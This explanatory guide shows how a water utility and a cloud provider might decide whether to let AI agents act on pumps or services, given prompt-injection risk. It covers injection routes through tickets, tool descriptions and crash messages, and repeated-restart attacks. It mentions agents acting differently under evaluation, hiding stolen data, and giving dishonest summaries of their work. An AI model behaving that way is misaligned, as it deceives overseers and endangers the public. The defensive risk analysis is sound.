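A utility can read the documents published under SB 53 before it chooses a model, but they may not cover all the risks it needs to assess. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A poisoned town water supply could reach that level, but a burst main would not. The law also doesn't require a developer to warn a utility about a new way to hijack its agents, so a utility that wants such warnings has to require them in its contract.

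## Making the decision for a particular system

Few laws settle whether a utility may connect an AI agent to its pumps, so the utility's managers usually have to decide. They can work through eight questions in order.

1. What can the agent change, including records that people or other programs rely on?
2. Who can put text or data in front of it?
3. What is the worst outcome an attacker could reach with full control of the model?
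4. Do limits outside the model cap that outcome?
5. How often do attackers who adapt to the agent succeed?
6. How much better is it than the best alternative without an agent?
7. Who accepts the residual risk?
8. What would make the utility withdraw the agent?

An engineer with the network diagrams can answer the first four questions without knowing how well the model resists prompt injection. If the worst outcome is trivial, the utility needs only light testing. If the worst outcome is a disaster that nothing would prevent, the managers can reject the agent without paying for tests.

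Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, developed a method for protecting utilities that also starts with consequences. *Consequence-driven, Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE) & Cyber-informed Engineering (CIE)* (2022), by the engineering firm West Yost, describes its four phases. Engineers rank the worst outcomes, study how the organisation's systems fit together, work out how an attacker would cause those outcomes, and add protections. According to West Yost's *Consequence Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering (CCE) for the Water Sector*, the method assumes that a capable, persistent attacker who targets a control system will get in. Its developers designed it for ordinary cyber attacks, but the assumption applies at least as well to AI agents.

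All dollar amounts, probabilities and workloads in the two worked examples are illustrative.

### What the agent can change and who can reach it

The managers should take the first list from the permissions on the agent's account, because a design document may be out of date. They should also include whatever depends on the agent's output. The ticket summariser can write only to one engineer's inbox, but if the purchasing department has a program that reads the summaries and orders parts, a hijacked summariser can order parts too. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of AI components and of everything that relies on them, which should reveal such links.

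The second list may be longer than it first appears. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* names web pages, documents, tickets and tool output as routes for an injection. If the utility has 40 contractors with five logins each, an attacker has 200 passwords to try to steal. If the ticket system also turns customers' emails into tickets, the attacker doesn't need a password. ASD's ACSC and its partners point out a less obvious route, the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does. Agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so the supplier of a minor tool can influence what the agent does.

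An attacker who knows which product the utility uses can also rehearse an attack on a copy of it. In *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides*, Lampe and Wright (2024) consider a public utility that has to disclose its projects. The engineers recommend publishing a general description that omits the names of the vendor, the product and the cloud provider. The water utility could do the same and still tell its customers what the agent is allowed to change.

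### The worst outcome and what limits it

In the same case study, the utility wants to monitor and control a booster pump station through the cloud. The vendor issues regular patches and offers 24-hour support, the cloud provider is reputable, and the connection is encrypted. An ordinary security reviewer would have few objections. But when the engineers assume that an attacker has defeated all of these protections, they find that switching the pumps on and off quickly could cause an 18-month outage.

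Lampe and Wright suggest a timer relay, a simple device with no network connection that can make a pump wait before it restarts. The station's designers had also removed one route of attack by choosing pumps that a plain relay turns on and off, instead of pumps with a networked variable-speed drive. The water utility can't copy that choice if it wants to vary its pumps' speeds, so it needs other limits.

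A rule that checks each command separately would not stop rapid switching, because "off" and "full speed" may both be permitted settings. The engineers estimate that rapid switching by the agent that changes settings could cost $50 million in ruined pumps and emergency water supplies. With timer relays and a pressure trip, the worst outcome they can find is a day of low pressure, costing $1 million.

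The agent that proposes settings can't switch pumps rapidly, because an engineer has to enter each change. The worst it can do is propose a single harmful speed that the engineer accepts, and the pressure trip limits the damage. The worst the summariser can do is leave something out. For example, an instruction in one ticket could make it omit another crew's report of a failing pump. An ordinary program that forwards every ticket marked urgent would prevent most of this harm, if the crews mark their tickets correctly.

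A small utility may find such changes easier than a large one. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing water systems against cyber-threats* reports an estimate that 80% of the necessary changes are relatively straightforward, although the laboratory is promoting its own method.

### An expected-loss calculation

The expected yearly loss from hijacks of the agent that changes settings is p × c × L, where p is the chance of a hijack in a year, c is the chance that a hijack gets past the containment, and L is the resulting loss.

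Published tests of one recent model were compatible with a 2% to 74% chance that at least one of a thousand injection attempts succeeds. If attackers make a thousand attempts a year, p could be anywhere in that range. With c at 1% and L at $50 million, the expected loss is between $10,000 and $370,000 a year. Suppose the agent would save $200,000 a year in electricity and repairs. It would break even if p were 40%, but nobody knows whether p is above or below that, so two careful managers could make opposite decisions.

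Timer relays and a pressure trip largely remove this problem. With L at $1 million, the expected loss is at most $7,400 a year, or $10,000 if a hijack is certain. The utility no longer needs to know p, and it can tolerate much more uncertainty about c. If the agent were certain to be hijacked once a year, it would still break even with one hijack in five getting past the software limits.

The relays and the trip can fail too. If they fail once in every 100 times the plant needs them, and each failure causes the $50 million loss, the maximum expected loss rises to about $11,000, which is still a small part of the benefit.

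### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats p as fixed, but attackers try harder when a target is worth more. Suppose a criminal can spend $5,000 preparing an attack that has a 1% chance of success. If the attack threatens $50 million of damage, the utility might pay a ransom of $2 million, so the criminal's average return would be $20,000. If the utility has capped the damage at $1 million, it might pay only $100,000, and the average return of $1,000 wouldn't cover the cost. The cap therefore reduces the loss and deters this criminal, though it may not deter a foreign government that wants to cause disruption. For the same reason, managers can't assume that p will stay the same when they give the agent more powers.

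Hijacks and containment failures may also be linked. The calculation should use the chance that containment fails when a skilled attacker controls the agent, which may be far higher than the failure rate in routine checks. An attacker may look for a gap in the containment before attempting the hijack, or use one stolen administrator password to hijack the agent and get past the containment. If c is 30% instead of 1%, the expected loss without the interlocks is at least $300,000, so the agent isn't worth having even with the lowest estimate of p. With the interlocks, the expected loss is between $6,000 and $222,000, and exceeds the benefit only near the top of that range.

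An average can also hide an unacceptable worst case. Without the interlocks, the chance of the $50 million accident is between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 135 a year. At the lower chance, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. But if the accident would kill 50 people, even that chance is at the limit HSE set for such accidents at major industrial sites, and the higher one is 37 times the limit. A utility with $20 million in reserves also can't rely on the average, because one such accident would bankrupt it.

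The utility therefore needs a limit on the worst case as well as a favourable average. It might reject any system in which a hijack could plausibly kill someone or leave more than one district without water for more than a day. It should apply this limit before comparing averages, and so reject the agent without interlocks regardless of the savings.

### Testing the actual agent

A utility that has limited the worst outcome still has to check that the limit works and measure how often smaller hijacks would waste its crews' time. Standard tests may not help much. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models had already reached the top of commonly used robustness tests. The utility should have adaptive attackers target a copy of its own agent, with realistic tickets and simulated pumps. CISA and its partners suggest starting with simple test equipment and moving to more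 realistic systems that include real hardware.

The number of successful attacks can be misleading. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection may contain the same attack many times, and that training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack. The utility should therefore ask its testers how many different methods worked, and it should repeat the tests after the vendor has trained the model on the results, in case the training made the agent easier to hijack.

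ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation. The test tickets should therefore look like an ordinary night's work, with the attacks mixed among realistic faults.

Testers should also attack the containment directly, by sending it forbidden commands and harmful sequences such as rapid switching.

### Comparing the agent with the alternative

The $200,000 is what the agent saves compared with the utility doing nothing. If a conventional program that reads only sensor data could save $170,000 by adjusting the pumps' speeds, the agent would add only $30,000. That extra saving would come from using what crews write in tickets, such as a report that a bearing is running hot. Without the interlocks, the agent would then break even when p is 6% instead of 40%.

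The utility could combine the two by letting the conventional program set routine speeds and asking the agent only for exceptions. If the agent proposes two exceptions a day and an engineer spends three minutes checking each, the checks take about 37 hours a year and cost about $2,200 at $60 an hour. Letting the agent make these changes itself would save only that money and a few minutes' delay. One round of adaptive testing would probably cost more than $2,200.

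The three uses therefore lead to different decisions.

| | Summarise tickets | Propose speeds | Change speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can change | One engineer's inbox | A list of proposals | Pump speeds, starts and stops |
| Worst outcome if hijacked | It hides an urgent fault | The engineer accepts a harmful speed | Rapid switching ruins the pumps |
| Main limit outside the model | Urgent tickets also go straight to the engineer | Independent sensor readings, pressure trip | Timer relays, pressure trip |
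| Best alternative | The engineer reads thirty tickets | A conventional program using sensor data | The proposing agent |
| Decision | Approve | Approve a trial with few proposals | Reject for now |

With the interlocks in place, the last use might be safe enough despite prompt injection, but the managers can still reject it because it offers almost nothing that the proposing agent doesn't. Managers of a station with no staff at night might decide differently, because an engineer who has to drive there takes much longer than three minutes.

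### Accepting the risk and withdrawing the agent

Whoever accepts the residual risk should have the authority to refuse it, and should not be the manager whose budget gets the savings. At the water utility, that person might be the operations director. The review board in Lampe and Wright's case study includes finance, IT, cyber security and engineering operations. Engineers could shape the project according to what an attack might do to the plant, which Lampe and Wright describe as a major change.

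The director should sign a short statement that lists the model version, the agent's permissions, the worst outcome, the limits that cap it and the date of the last tests. The approval should expire after a year. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend naming the owner of the risk in the organisation's policies, so that someone remains responsible after a project team breaks up.

The utility should also decide in advance which conditions would end the approval. These are separate from the reasons an engineer may switch the agent off for an hour, such as strange behavior. For the proposing agent, the conditions might be as follows.

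| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes a speed that the permission rules should have blocked | Suspend it until engineers find and fix the gap |
| Engineers accept more than one in ten deliberately bad test proposals | Suspend it until they have a better way to check |
| The vendor changes the model, or can't say which model ran | Go back to summaries until testers repeat the tests |
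| Staff miss a scheduled shutdown drill | Suspend it until they hold the drill |
| The director who signed leaves | Let the approval lapse after 30 days unless a successor signs |
| The gain over the conventional program falls below the running cost for six months | Retire the agent |

The shift engineer should be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone, but restoring it should require the director's approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend keeping a known-good version to go back to. An older model may be easier to hijack, so the utility should restore the older, narrower permissions along with it.

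### A cloud-operations agent

A cloud provider can go through the same questions for an agent that reads error logs, restarts services and changes settings in 20 regions. Any customer can get text to the agent by running a program that crashes with a carefully worded message. A hijacked agent could disable every region, and no relay or pressure trip would stop it. It could also leak data, and Li, Niu and colleagues note that it can hide stolen data in its encrypted traffic to the model's provider, where ordinary monitoring tools can hardly recognise it.

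Limits on single actions aren't enough here either. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a planted log entry makes an agent restart the same service repeatedly. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service down. If a restart takes three minutes, 20 an hour would cause a continuous outage, whereas a fixed cap of two an hour would limit downtime to six minutes an hour.

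RATION counts the agent's tool calls, including those that change something. It sets a threshold that 95% of similar past tasks stayed below. When the agent reaches the threshold, RATION holds the next call, tells the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold by half. It reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks and to at most 1.4% on the others, without preventing much legitimate work. But a threshold of ten calls would rise to about 76 after five warnings, so a persistently hijacked agent could still do a lot of damage. RATION can also enforce fixed totals that the user specifies, and the provider should rely on those for restarts.

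The provider's main protections are staged changes, rollback and separate accounts. It applies each change to one region first, and a program outside the agent's control restores the previous settings if errors increase. The account that reads logs can't change anything, and neither it nor the account that restarts services can access the backups. But rollback can't recover leaked data, and an attacker could write a setting that causes no trouble until it has reached every region.

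If staging works, a hijack costs $2 million for an hour's outage in one region. Staging fails in 1% of hijacks, and the provider then loses all 20 regions for a day, which costs $960 million. The average cost of a hijack is therefore about $11.6 million, more than four-fifths of it from staging failures. With p between 2% and 74%, the expected loss is between $230,000 and $8.6 million a year. If the agent shortens outages enough to save $3 million a year, the decision again depends on p.

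The provider can give each region its own agent and accounts, so that no single account can affect more than one region. This reduces the worst outcome of one hijack to a day's outage in that region, which would cost $48 million, and the average cost to about $2.5 million. The agents would then be worth having even if one hijack a year were certain. But a customer who runs the same program in every region could send the same malicious message to all 20 agents. So the provider also needs a small, conventional program that the agents can't reach and that allows changes in only one region at a time. This program serves as an interlock, but it is still software, so its administrator should not also control the regional accounts.

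### How a deployment fails after approval

An agent can meet every condition when it is approved and become dangerous later. Staff may give it another tool to save time, or add a permission during an emergency and forget to remove it. The warning sign is a difference between the agent's current permissions and those the director approved. Temporary permissions should expire automatically, so that staff who still need them have to ask again.

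Other people and programs may also come to depend on the agent. In the purchasing example from ASD's ACSC and its partners, other agents gradually begin to trust the purchasing agent's output. A utility may discover such dependence only when it switches its agent off and a seemingly unrelated department complains.

Test results become outdated when the model changes, even if the new model is better overall. In Anthropic's June 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests. A different model may also do the work under the same name. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, describes how a classifier sent some of Claude Fable 5's hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable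 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A utility therefore needs to know which model handled each ticket to tell whether its test results still apply.

Logs are less trustworthy if the agent writes them. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the June system card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work in 65.2% of cases in one test, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. But an attacker who hijacks an agent can tell it to lie. A separate program should therefore record the agent's actions in an official log that the agent has no permission to write to, so that investigators don't have to rely on the agent's account. Even an accurate record of the agent's actions can be wrong about the physical world. Lampe and Wright ask what would happen if a remote system showed that a chlorine tank had chemicals when it was empty and nobody visited it any more.

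A shutdown plan may also never have been practised, and the clearest sign is that nobody can give the date of the last drill. The utility may not get to choose when it needs the plan. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, and paddo writes that access returned in July. Customers therefore went without the model for at least two and a half weeks. The utility in Lampe and Wright's case study has a contract to staff manual operation for up to two weeks, which is shorter than that outage.
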